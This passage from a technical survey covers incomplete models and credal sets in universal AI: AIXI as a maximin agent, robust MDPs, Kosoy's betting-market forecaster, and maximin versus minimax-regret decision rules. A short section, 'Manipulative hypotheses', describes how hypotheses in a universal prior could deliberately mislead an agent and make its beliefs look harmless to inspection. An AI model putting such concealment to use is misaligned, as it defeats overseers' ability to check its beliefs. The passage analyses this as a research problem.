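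The fourth row of the table matters more. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure because it includes programs that may stop. Kosoy's definition excludes these programs, even though no algorithm can identify them all. This is allowed because a definition doesn't have to be an algorithm. The prior therefore has no missing probability, and what it leaves open comes from the oracle by design.

The inequality behind AIXI's guarantees holds here in a weaker form. If the true environment μ belongs to the set of some program x, then at least one member of the prior assigns the percepts a probability at least ζ(x) times their probability under μ. Other members may assign them a much lower probability, because they use a different environment from the same set.

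Kosoy also considers limits on a program's running time, its memory, its coin tosses or the number of entries it looks up. These limits keep equally powerful agents off a Bayesian agent's list, but a program with an oracle can still be true of a world that contains such an agent, because the program can read an entry quickly however hard that entry would be to compute. She also lets programs keep a hidden memory from one step to the next, which makes a difference only when computing time is limited.

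These limits apply only to the models. The agent still has to compare policies over all possible tables, and Kosoy concedes that it is far from obvious how to build a feasible agent of this kind. The difficulty also appears in much simpler problems. Kosoy and Pathak studied repeated one-step choices in which each model is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. They found an efficient learning algorithm for one special case, but several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably doesn't exist.

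### Who decides what belongs in the set?

The set leaves out some of the environments that fit the observations so far. A set containing all of them would be nearly useless, because almost any future is compatible with a finite history, and some of those futures are terrible whatever the agent does.

In Kosoy's construction, each program defines its set before the agent has observed anything, and the agent holds many sets at once. The resulting prior is still a single credal set, but the weights make it very different from a pool of all the environments. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and under an informative model one policy guarantees 0.6 and another guarantees 0.3. Under an uninformative model that allows every environment, both guarantee 0. If the agent pools the two models, both policies still guarantee 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it instead gives the informative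 model a weight of 0.9 and the uninformative one 0.1, the guarantees are 0.54 and 0.27. The uninformative model adds 0 to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The model that allows every environment includes one in which the agent dies of a stroke within seconds. With a weighted prior over models, this possibility need not dominate the agent's plans, because another model in the prior can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke.

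One very large set can also make learning impossible, an objection that *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses. Suppose the set contains all distributions over infinite sequences of bits. After a thousand 1s in a row, the distributions that allowed for this still include some in which the next bit is certainly 1 and some in which it is certainly 0, so the agent knows no more about the next bit than it did at the start. The paper recommends "near-ignorance" sets, which make only weak assumptions. A prior over many sets instead addresses the problem by including constraints that evidence can support or contradict.

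The meaning of the weights on those constraints is less clear. A Bayesian weight is usually the probability that a hypothesis is the true one, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several incomplete models can be true at once. For example, a lever that gives seeds at least 60% of the time also gives them at least half the time. One way to justify the weights is to start from a prior over complete descriptions that are too complicated to use, and replace each with a simpler constraint that it satisfies. The constraint inherits the description's weight. Alternatively, the weights can express priorities. The agent tries to do well under every model on its list but accepts larger losses under complex models, which are harder to learn.

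### Robust Markov decision processes

Sets can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for example, proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets when the source of the data varies. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on a similar idea, called robust Markov decision processes, since the mid-2000s. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an agent with a finite record of past moves between states. The agent estimates the probability of each move from the record and allows every probability within some margin of the estimate, with smaller margins where it has more data. The allowed probabilities form an uncertainty set, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set.

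If the estimate for a lever is 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the set allows any chance of seeds from 0.6 to 0.8, and more data would narrow this range. The bakery model, by contrast, leaves possibilities open because it doesn't describe how the owners decide, and a longer record of Mondays would not necessarily narrow them down.

According to Appel and Kosoy, most work on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that the set is a ball around a central process, and that the agent trains on that process. The centre is typically a simulator, and the ball allows for differences between the simulator and the real world. Their agent learns from the world directly. It starts with a list of candidate models and isn't told which are true.

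The two approaches also differ in what may change over time. In Grand-Clément's basic problem, the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly comes to a fork where one action leads to a reward and the other to nothing. The set contains two environments, which differ in which action leads to the reward. An agent that uses the same odds at every visit can guarantee only half of the possible return. If the discount weights shrink by a tenth at every step, an agent that picks at random once, sees the result and then always takes the rewarding action can guarantee about 90%.

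This works only because the arrangement at the fork never changes. Appel and Kosoy let the environment choose its probabilities again at every step, in any way that depends on the history, as long as they stay within the set that the model gives for the agent's action. If the arrangement could change in this way, the agent would learn nothing from the first visit about the second, and no policy could guarantee more than half. Kosoy's oracle programs can keep the arrangement fixed by reading the same table entry at every visit, or let it change by reading a new entry each time.

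To make computation manageable, researchers usually assume that an uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that an agent can then find the best policy with much the same step-by-step calculations as in an ordinary Markov decision process. These methods fail without the assumption, and Grand-Clément shows that even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

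Mixing models by weight can destroy this property. If the first bit counts as the state, the edge in the two-bit example and the model with fair coins are both rectangular. In their half-and-half mixture, the chance that the second bit differs from the first can be as high as 5/6 after a 0, but only if it is 1/2 after a 1. A rectangular set would allow 5/6 in both cases at once. An agent with a prior over incomplete models therefore can't rely on planning for each state separately, even if each model alone would allow it.

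## What do sets of models change in universal prediction?

Kosoy's universal incomplete prior consists of sets of environments by design. AIXI's single mixture also amounts to a credal set if we interpret the probability it leaves unassigned as a gap in its programs' predictions rather than as the chance that the agent dies. Under that interpretation and the usual assumptions about rewards, AIXI already follows the maximin rule.

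### Death or silence

For an environment ν and a history h, the probability missing after h is

L(h) = ν(h) − Σ_e ν(he)

where the sum runs over all the percepts e that could come next. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret L(h) as the probability that the agent dies at that point. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. They prove that for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

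Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent prefers, but here it can, because death always counts as 0. If rewards are shifted from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, death gets the best possible reward, and Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will then seek death.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying provably goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true chance. Each new percept counts against the programs that would have stopped, and the agent never observes its own death. AIXI can still expect to die if it takes an action it hasn't tried.

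In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of his work with Hutter, Wyeth argues against the death interpretation on two grounds. Programs tend to stop after histories that are simple to describe, and many of those histories have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. It might predict darkness from then on, with its actions having no further effect. Wyeth prefers to interpret a program that stops as making no further predictions, rather than as predicting that the percepts will end.

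### The core of a semimeasure

If the missing probability is a gap, many probability distributions are compatible with the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter collect them in a set called the core:

Core(ν) = { p : p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A }

Here p is an ordinary probability distribution over endless histories. The missing probability at a history h counts towards ν(A) only if A happens however h continues. Dividing the missing probability at each history in any way among its possible continuations gives a member of the core.

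The earlier example mixed, in equal parts, a program that gives seeds probability 1 and a program stuck in a loop. The core of this mixture contains every distribution in which seeds have a probability of at least one half. The event "seeds or no seeds" has probability 1 in all of these distributions, because any continuation must begin with one or the other.

The Choquet integral, which the French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, gives a kind of expected value for a semimeasure. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

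∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

For an ordinary probability distribution, this integral equals the expected value. Suppose getting seeds is worth 3 to the bird and getting none is worth 1. The bird is certain to get at least 1, and the probability of getting at least any higher amount up to 3 is one half. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 2.

The worst distribution in the core gives seeds a probability of one half, so its expected value is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as the Choquet integral. The two values are always equal for semimeasures of this kind. Every member p of the core satisfies p(f ≥ b) ≥ ν(f ≥ b) for every b, so no member has an expected value below the integral. The member that puts each piece of missing probability on the worst continuation satisfies all these inequalities with equality, so its expected value is the integral. The Choquet integral is therefore the lower expectation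 of the core, and an agent that maximises it follows the maximin rule.

### AIXI as a maximin agent

A second formula for the same number is easier to compare with AIXI's. Let g(h) be the utility that is guaranteed after history h, meaning the lowest utility of any endless continuation. As the history grows, g can only rise, since each step rules some continuations out. The Choquet value of a policy is

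g(start) + Σ_h ν(h) · [g(h) − g(h⁻)]

where h⁻ is h without its last step, and ν(h) is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce h.

Suppose that utility is the discounted sum of rewards, that no reward is negative, and that 0 is a possible reward. In the worst continuation every later reward is 0, so g(h) is the sum of the discounted rewards so far. The guarantee starts at 0, each bracket is the latest reward times its discount weight, and the formula becomes AIXI's usual value (apart from the division by the total discount weight, which doesn't affect the choice of policy). Wyeth and Hutter prove this equality. AIXI takes a Bayesian average over its programs, but it treats whatever they leave undetermined as if an adversary would decide it.

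The two interpretations differ when 0 is not a possible reward. This is the case in the example of the cautious and greedy policies, which Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a safe reward of 1, while action 2 gives an even chance of either a reward of 2 or no further percepts. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

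On the credal interpretation, an adversary fills the lost steps with the lowest possible reward, which is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the reward of 2 at step t only if it has survived t even chances, so its expected reward at that step is 2 · 2^(−t) + 1 · (1 − 2^(−t)), or 1 + 2^(−t). The discount weight of step t is 2^(−t), and the value is

Σ_t 2^(−t) · (1 + 2^(−t)) = 4/3

Always taking action 2 is now the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the Choquet value exceeds 2/3 here, but the reversal follows from this arithmetic. The maximin agent is the bolder of the two because the worst reward it considers possible is still better than death.

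The perilous environment also shows how shifting the rewards can change an agent's preference. Subtracting 1 from every reward means that action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives either 1 or an end to the percepts. On the death interpretation, action 1 is now worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent's preference reverses. On the credal interpretation, both values fall by 1, from 1 and 4/3 to 0 and 1/3, so the preference stays the same. This is an advantage of the credal interpretation, but it requires the agent to know the lowest possible reward. With the original rewards, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards brings the value of always taking action 2 back down to 2/3, even if no action ever gives 0.

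### What the credal interpretation does for computability

Wyeth and Hutter wanted a version of AIXI that could pursue goals other than a sum of rewards. They allow any continuous utility function, which means that very late events can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first time it takes a certain action. The agent has to take the action eventually to get the reward, but it would always get more by waiting one more step.

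With general utilities, the choice of interpretation affects how hard the values are to compute. AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, so an algorithm can approximate each ν(h) from below. The brackets in the formula with g are never negative, so if g is computable, the algorithm can also approximate the whole sum from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable whenever the utility function is. The highest value that any policy can achieve is then lower semicomputable too, because an algorithm can work on all the policies in parallel and keep the best estimate so far.

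The value may not be lower semicomputable if death has a utility of its own. It then depends on L(h), the probability that the history ends at h. L(h) is the difference between two quantities that the algorithm can only approximate from below, so its estimate of L(h) may rise and fall many times. The standard value on the death interpretation is not in general lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative.

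The gain is modest because the agent still can't compute its best action. Approximating two values from below does not show which is larger. Wyeth and Hutter also caution that treating semimeasures as imprecise probabilities does not in itself justify preparing for the worst. They suggest looking for a well-founded way to fill the gap instead.

### Normalization

Solomonoff had already proposed one way to fill it. For a sequence of bits, with no actions involved, his normalized mixture divides the probability of each possible next bit by the total for both:

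ξ_norm(b | x) = ξ(xb) / (ξ(x0) + ξ(x1))

This hands the missing probability to the programs that are still making predictions, in proportion to what they predict. In the bird's case, it raises the probability of seeds from one half to 1. The result is an ordinary probability distribution, and it belongs to the core, because normalizing never lowers the probability of any finite sequence. The values in the perilous environment show how much depends on what an agent does with the gap:

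| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case over the core | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

If the percepts can stop, normalization is dangerous because the agent acts as if they couldn't. Pure prediction doesn't carry this danger, and there normalization solves a problem that had been open for years.

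### Predicting some of the bits

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable probability distribution generates the data. Consider a sequence such as

00 11 11 00 11 00 …

in which every second bit copies the one before it, while the other bits may be anything at all. There need not be any computable distribution behind the whole sequence. Yet Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, observe that any child would soon predict the copies. Whether the universal mixture would do so is one of the questions that Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, put to the field, and experts had tried for six years to answer it.

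The question has practical analogues. In handwriting recognition, the data alternate between images and their labels. A simple rule may map each image to its label even if no simple rule generates the images.

AIXI's mixture may not learn to copy the free bits, even though one program on its list tosses a coin for each free bit and then copies it. Bayes' rule increases a program's weight according to its accuracy on the whole sequence. A program that happens to predict ten free bits correctly gains a factor of about a thousand over the coin-tosser, so it can be unsure about several copies without losing all of that gain. The usual proof bounds the mixture's total error relative to the coin-tosser, so it allows mistakes on the copies if better guesses on the free bits make up for them.

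Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized mixture nevertheless succeeds. Suppose a program looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If the program always halts, makes infinitely many predictions on the sequence, and is never wrong there, then the probability that the normalized mixture gives to the correct bit converges to 1 at the points where the program makes a prediction, however the other bits arise.

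The proof compares the programs that continue the true history with a wrong bit to those that continue it with the right one. An algorithm can check any program's output against the rule and cut it off at the first violation. This turns every program that gets the next bit wrong into one that prints the true history plus the wrong bit and then halts. Changing the last bit of the output adds only a constant to the length of such a program, so the total weight of the wrong continuations is at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print exactly the true string and halt. In 2010 Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky showed that, for any infinite sequence, the weight of the programs that print exactly the first n bits and halt becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with those bits. The weight of the wrong continuations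 therefore becomes negligible too.

Without normalization, convergence can fail even for simple copying. Lattimore and colleagues build a string at which nearly every program stops. They pick a number n and, whenever the mixture gives one of the string's two possible one-bit extensions a probability above 2^(−n), they append the other bit. Each step loses at least 2^(−n) of probability, so the process must end, and when it does, the two extensions together have a probability of at most 2^(1−n). The string can be reproduced from n, which takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to specify, so its own probability is far higher than that of its extensions, and almost all of it is missing at the next step. They join infinitely many such strings together and then double every bit, so that every second bit copies the one before it. On the resulting sequence, the mixture's probability for the copied bit fails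 to converge to 1.

The raw mixture still favours the right bit. Suppose it assigns probability 0.3 to the correct copy and 0.001 to the opposite bit, with the remaining probability missing. Normalization raises the 0.3 to about 0.997. The original figure was low because some programs had stopped, not because the evidence for copying was weak.

Wyeth takes this as support for treating the missing probability as a gap, and he knows of no other sensible high-level explanation of the result. The argument supports the credal interpretation better than the maximin rule. The core still contains distributions that put the missing 0.699 on the wrong bit, so an agent that plans for the worst member would treat the copy as unreliable at every such point. Normalization helps by choosing a good member of the set.

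Lattimore and colleagues note that their result gives no rate of convergence. It also covers rules that determine a bit, but not rules that give it a probability, such as "nine copies out of ten are correct". They suspect that the result fails for rules whose program may run forever instead of abstaining, such as a rule that predicts a 1 if a certain program halts and gives no answer if it doesn't.

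### What a maximin forecaster learns

An agent could also put the copying rule on its list directly, as an incomplete model. Kosoy proved a theorem about such agents in a simplified setting, where actions affect the rewards but not the observations, as when someone bets on the weather. The agent learns the same amount whatever it does, so it never has to explore.

The agent's prior is Ψ = pΦ + (1 − p)Φ′, where Φ is the incomplete model of interest, p > 0 is its weight, and Φ′ is the weighted mixture of all the other models. The agent follows a maximin policy for Ψ. According to the theorem, if the true environment is anywhere in Φ, then with probability one the agent eventually does at least as well as Φ allows it to guarantee. More exactly, at each point the agent's expected utility may fall short of the most it could guarantee under Φ by changing its plan from there on, but this shortfall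 goes to zero, even relative to the probability of reaching that point and the remaining discount weight.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every bit it guesses correctly. Under the copying rule, it can guarantee 1 for each copied bit, and an expected one half for each free bit by tossing a coin. Kosoy's agent needs only the copying rule for this guarantee, while a comparable theorem for a Bayesian agent would require the true source of the free bits to be on its list.

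The proof first simplifies the prior to pΦ + (1 − p)ν*, where ν* is a single environment in Φ′ chosen so that every maximin policy for Ψ is also a maximin policy for the simplified prior. The agent can therefore be treated as if ν* were its only alternative to Φ. Let μ be the true environment. With probability one, either the predictions of ν* converge to those of μ, or the probability that ν* gives to the observations becomes negligible relative to the probability under μ. In the first case, preparing for ν* is as good as preparing for μ, and in the second, the influence of ν* becomes negligible.

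The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because it compares whole plans, judged from the start. If the agent's policy has a higher expected total in the true environment than in the worst environment of Φ, then changes of plan made late enough affect the total too little to close the gap. From that point on, the theorem no longer requires the agent to choose well. It applies with full force only when the true environment is as bad for the agent as Φ permits.

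### Forecasts as market prices

In later work, Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, separated prediction from choice. Her forecaster has a countable list of incomplete models, and after each observation it gives a single probability distribution over the rest of the sequence. The main theorem is that if the true distribution belongs to some model M on the list, then with probability one

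distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0

Here Fₙ is the forecast after n observations, and Mₙ is the model M updated on those observations. If several models on the list are true, the forecast converges to each of them. The theorem holds even if the data come from an adversary who knows the forecasts and tries to make them fail, as long as the adversary stays within M.

For the copied bits, this means the forecast's probability of a correct copy converges to 1, both for the next copy and for the copy any fixed number of steps ahead. Models can also constrain probabilities. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires only that each always has a probability of at least 0.1. This model describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Her theorem also covers rules like "nine copies out of ten are correct". Lattimore and colleagues had to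 leave such rules open for the normalized mixture, but her theorem is about a different predictor.

The forecaster is a betting market in which imaginary gamblers bet against the forecast. A gambler can buy a ticket whose payout depends on future observations, at a price equal to its expected payout under the forecast.

Each model has its own gamblers. If the forecast is outside the model, a gambler buys a ticket whose expected payout is higher under every distribution in the model than under the forecast. Such a ticket exists by the Hahn–Banach theorem, which here guarantees that a flat boundary can separate a point from a convex set that doesn't contain it. If the model is true, the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, so a gambler who could keep making such bets would almost surely make an unlimited profit. Some tickets take a long time to pay out, so the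 gambler waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones.

The forecaster chooses its prices so that no gambler can make an unlimited profit without also risking unlimited debt. Suppose there are two gamblers, and a ticket pays 1 if the next copy is correct. Anna trusts the copying rule and buys 1 − q tickets when the price is q. Ben thinks copies are correct half the time, so he buys ½ − q tickets, and sells when q is above ½. At a price of 3/4, Anna buys the quarter of a ticket that Ben sells, so together they can't win anything from the market. If the copy is correct, Anna gains 1/16 and Ben loses 1/16. If Ben has a budget of 1, he runs out of money after sixteen correct copies. With only Anna left, the price has to rise to 1 to stop her from winning.

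Kosoy proves that suitable prices exist for any countable collection of gamblers. For any combined bet, a fixed-point theorem gives a forecast against which the bet cannot win. Each gambler has a limited budget and a weight in the combination, so their total weighted losses are bounded. Since the combined bet never makes a profit, one gambler can win only what the others lose. The profits of a true model's gamblers are therefore bounded, which is possible only if the forecast converges to the model.

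Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, which uses a similar market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Older methods for combining "sleeping experts", forecasters who sometimes abstain, can already handle the copied bits if the aim is to predict only the next observation. Her models go further because they can constrain any property of the future, such as whether the next number will be odd.

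The convergence in Kosoy's theorem is weaker than what a Bayesian forecaster achieves when the true distribution is on its list. The Bayesian's forecasts become accurate for all future events at once, however distant. The theorem measures convergence with a distance that gives less weight to observations further ahead, and how quickly the weight declines has to be fixed before the forecaster starts. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider computing time.

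The forecast is a single distribution, so an agent could maximise expected utility under it. Sets of models can therefore improve prediction without a worst-case rule, but the agent would not learn from accurate prediction alone what untried actions lead to.

### Manipulative hypotheses

A known worry about the universal mixture is that some of its short programs may describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might work out that agents elsewhere rely on such a mixture. They could then arrange for their program to predict an agent's percepts correctly for a long time, then make a false prediction when it would lead the agent to do something they want.

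The universal incomplete prior seems to have the same weakness. A program that never consults the oracle is an ordinary environment, so the list can still include such worlds. Kosoy has conceded that, as far as she can tell, incomplete models don't help. She thinks the solution must come from a carefully designed prior. For an agent that must infer what people value, for instance, the prior might draw on knowledge of neurobiology.

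It is hard to see what would play that role in a prior over environments in general, where the same problem arises. Inspecting the agent's beliefs may not help either, because a hypothesis that can manipulate them could also make them look harmless. Kosoy expects experience with weaker agents to help little, since the problem appears only once an agent can reason in detail about minds far more capable than ours. Convergence theorems don't exclude this kind of manipulation either, because they allow any finite number of bad predictions, and a single one at the wrong moment could be enough.

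## How do expected utility, maximin and minimax regret choose?

An agent that keeps a credal set, instead of reducing it to a single forecast, can choose by maximin or minimax regret. These two rules can lead to different choices, and either can lead to a different choice than expected utility would.

### One choice, three rules

Let Φ be the set of environments that a model allows. The rules choose these policies:

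- Expected utility: arg max_π Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)
- Maximin: arg max_π min_{ν ∈ Φ} V(π, ν)
- Minimax regret: arg min_π max_{ν ∈ Φ} [max_π′ V(π′, ν) − V(π, ν)]

Only expected utility needs the weights w(ν). The other rules need only the set.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options ("arms") with unknown chances of giving a reward. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or nothing. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks both chances anew at every step. Past rewards therefore don't help predict future ones, and the agent can treat each step as a separate choice.

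With a uniform prior over the two ranges, the average reward is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so expected utility chooses arm 2. Maximin also chooses arm 2, because its worst-case reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

For minimax regret, suppose the agent takes arm 1 with probability q. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, the agent should have taken arm 2, and its regret is 0.5q. If they are 0.7 and 0.4, it should have taken arm 1, and its regret is 0.3(1 − q). For any q, the largest regret over the ranges is one of these two. Raising q increases the first and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 3/8.

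| Policy | Average under the uniform prior | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Arm 1 with chance 3/8 | 0.5625 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

An agent that couldn't randomise would take arm 2 under all three rules. Randomising never raises expected utility under a single distribution, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the options. It can help under maximin and minimax regret. Suppose exactly one of the village's two bakeries opens today, and the newcomer only has time to walk to one. If she picks one herself, she isn't guaranteed bread, but if she tosses a coin, she has an even chance of bread whichever one opens. This works only if the owners can't see the result of the toss before they decide which bakery to open.

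Aryal and colleagues report that their maximin agent has a lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent, but each Bayesian agent in their comparison is certain of one pair of chances. One that is certain of 0.7 and 0.4 takes arm 1, and loses 0.5 per step if the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would take arm 2, as the maximin agent does. Their experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply. Taking arm 1 with chance 3/8 limits worst-case regret further than maximin does, so the experiment doesn't show that maximin is the best way to limit it.

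### A bet on which they all differ

Suppose an agent can stake any part x of a dollar, at even odds, on an event with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.7. Its expected gain is (2p − 1)x, which lies between −0.2x and 0.4x.

With a uniform prior, p is 0.55 on average and the expected gain is 0.1x, so an expected-utility maximiser stakes the whole dollar. A maximin agent stakes nothing, because any stake could have a negative expected gain. It would also refuse a bet against the event, whose expected gain could be as low as −0.4x. A minimax regret agent compares the 0.4(1 − x) it misses if p is 0.7 with the 0.2x it loses if p is 0.4. These are equal at x = 2/3, so it stakes about 67 cents.

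Kosoy has observed that a maximin agent with a credal set and a utility linear in money never needs to stake only part of its money on a single bet. The lower expectation of the gain is proportional to the stake, so staking either everything or nothing is optimal.

The textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes a rule between expected utility and maximin. The agent starts from a baseline prior w. An imagined opponent can change this prior to make the agent's policy look worse, but pays a price ξ for each unit of distance from the baseline, measured by relative entropy. Once the opponent has made the best change, the policy's value is

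−ξ · log Σ_ν w(ν) · exp(−V(π, ν)/ξ)

When ξ is very large, the formula penalizes changes to the prior so heavily that it gives the ordinary expected value. As ξ approaches zero, it gives the worst value among the environments with positive weight. If the baseline prior for the bet puts weight one half on p = 0.4 and one half on p = 0.7, the best stake is about 1.16ξ dollars, up to a maximum of one dollar. An agent with ξ = 0.5 stakes about 58 cents. The rule therefore allows any degree of caution, but the axioms behind it don't specify how to measure the penalty for changing the prior.

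Maximin is also a game of this kind, in which the agent picks a policy and the opponent picks a prior without penalty. Under fairly general conditions, the result is the same whichever player moves first. The maximin policy is then also a best policy under one prior, called the worst-case prior. In the choice between the two arms, this prior assigns probability 1 to the chances being 0.3 and 0.4.

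A maximin agent could therefore look like a Bayesian agent, but its worst-case prior depends on its preferences. If the agent preferred the arms not to pay, its worst-case prior would assign probability 1 to the highest chances of paying, 0.7 and 0.8. AIXI's prior stays the same whatever it is rewarded for. For this reason, the chapter recommends inspecting the worst-case prior but not treating it as the agent's beliefs.

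### Regret compared with whom?

*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) illustrates Savage's rule with a table of dollar payoffs. A state specifies everything the person choosing doesn't control.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 18 | 7 | 4 | 12 |

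The highest payoffs in the three states are 10, 30 and 7. Action 2 falls short of them by 9, 0 and 6, so its largest regret is 9. Minimax regret picks action 2, even though its worst-case payoff is the lowest of the three actions. Maximin picks action 3.

Bonanno is interested in regret as a feeling. Someone who takes action 1 and receives 10 dollars can't tell state 1 from state 2, so she doesn't know that she could have had 30. If the rule counts only the regret she would knowingly feel, it picks action 1. For a learning agent, regret normally measures lost reward, whether or not the agent finds out about the loss.

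Savage's regret compares an action with the best one for somebody who knows the state. Kosoy's incomplete models consist of probability distributions over states, and she compares a strategy with the best one for somebody who knows the distribution. Let u(s, w) be the utility of strategy s in state w, and let μ be a distribution over states. If Savage's regret is averaged over the states, the two versions are

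- state by state: E_μ[max_t u(t, w) − u(s, w)]
- against the best reply to μ: max_t E_μ[u(t, w)] − E_μ[u(s, w)]

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing the result of a fair coin toss. Its regret is one half in the state-by-state version, because someone who knew the result would always guess correctly. In Kosoy's version its regret is zero, because someone who knew only that the coin was fair could do no better.

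The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose that, in the choice between the two arms, a state fixes which arms would pay this time, and that the arms pay independently. Taking arm 1 then causes regret only if arm 2 would have paid and arm 1 doesn't. If the arms pay with chances 0.3 and 0.8, the probability of regret is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for arm 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for arm 2. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.42. The agent equalises its average regret in the two cases by taking arm 1 with chance 0.45, compared with 0.375 under Kosoy's version.

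The two versions give a policy the same largest regret if the set contains every distribution over the states. This is because Kosoy's regret is always largest at a corner of the set, and the corners are then the distributions that make one state certain, one for each state.

Kosoy's benchmark suits a learning agent better, because an agent can learn the odds of a coin and then do nearly as well as somebody who knew them from the start. No policy can come close to somebody who knows the results of a thousand tosses in advance. The minimax regret formula at the beginning of this section uses her kind of benchmark, since the best policy for an environment that involves chance is chosen without knowing how the chance events will turn out.

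### What maximin gives up

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment that became a standard objection to Savage's axioms. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences. If someone would rather bet on black from urn A than black from urn B, the probability of black in urn B must be below one half. The same reasoning applies to red, so the probabilities of black and red in urn B would add up to less than 1.

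Savage recognized that people's beliefs can be vague. He told Karl Popper in 1957 that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, but he despaired of finding one.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gives axioms that allow Ellsberg's preferences and lead to maximin. The axioms concern preferences between acts, each of which gives a lottery over prizes in each state. Mixing two acts means letting a random device decide which one applies.

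They weaken the independence axiom, which says that if someone prefers f to g, she must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any act h. Consider a maximin agent that values money linearly and considers every proportion of colours in urn B possible. Let f be a bet on black from urn B, g a sure payment of $30, and h a bet on red from urn B. The agent prefers g to f, since f guarantees nothing.

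Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen act or h. With f, the agent bets on black after heads and on red after tails, so it has an even chance of $100, worth $50, whatever urn B contains. With g, it gets $30 after heads but may get nothing after tails if the urn holds no red balls, so the mixture guarantees an expected payoff of only $15. The agent now prefers the mixture with f, which violates independence. Economists call this hedging, because the bet on red offsets the weakness of the bet on black.

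Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't hedge anything. Their full list of axioms is:

1. Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: mixing both acts with the same constant act doesn't change the preference between them.
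3. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse than g.
4. Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

They prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that

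f is at least as good as g if and only if min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(f)] ≥ min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(g)]

With the sixth axiom, C is unique.

The proof first assigns each act a value, which is the utility of an equally good constant act. Certainty-independence makes this value scale and shift as an expected value would. Uncertainty aversion keeps the value of a mixture from falling below the average of its parts' values. So for any act, some probability distribution gives that act an expected utility equal to its value, and gives every other act an expected utility of at least its own value. This step uses a theorem about separating convex sets, as Kosoy's betting market does. The set C contains all the distributions found this way, plus their mixtures and limits.

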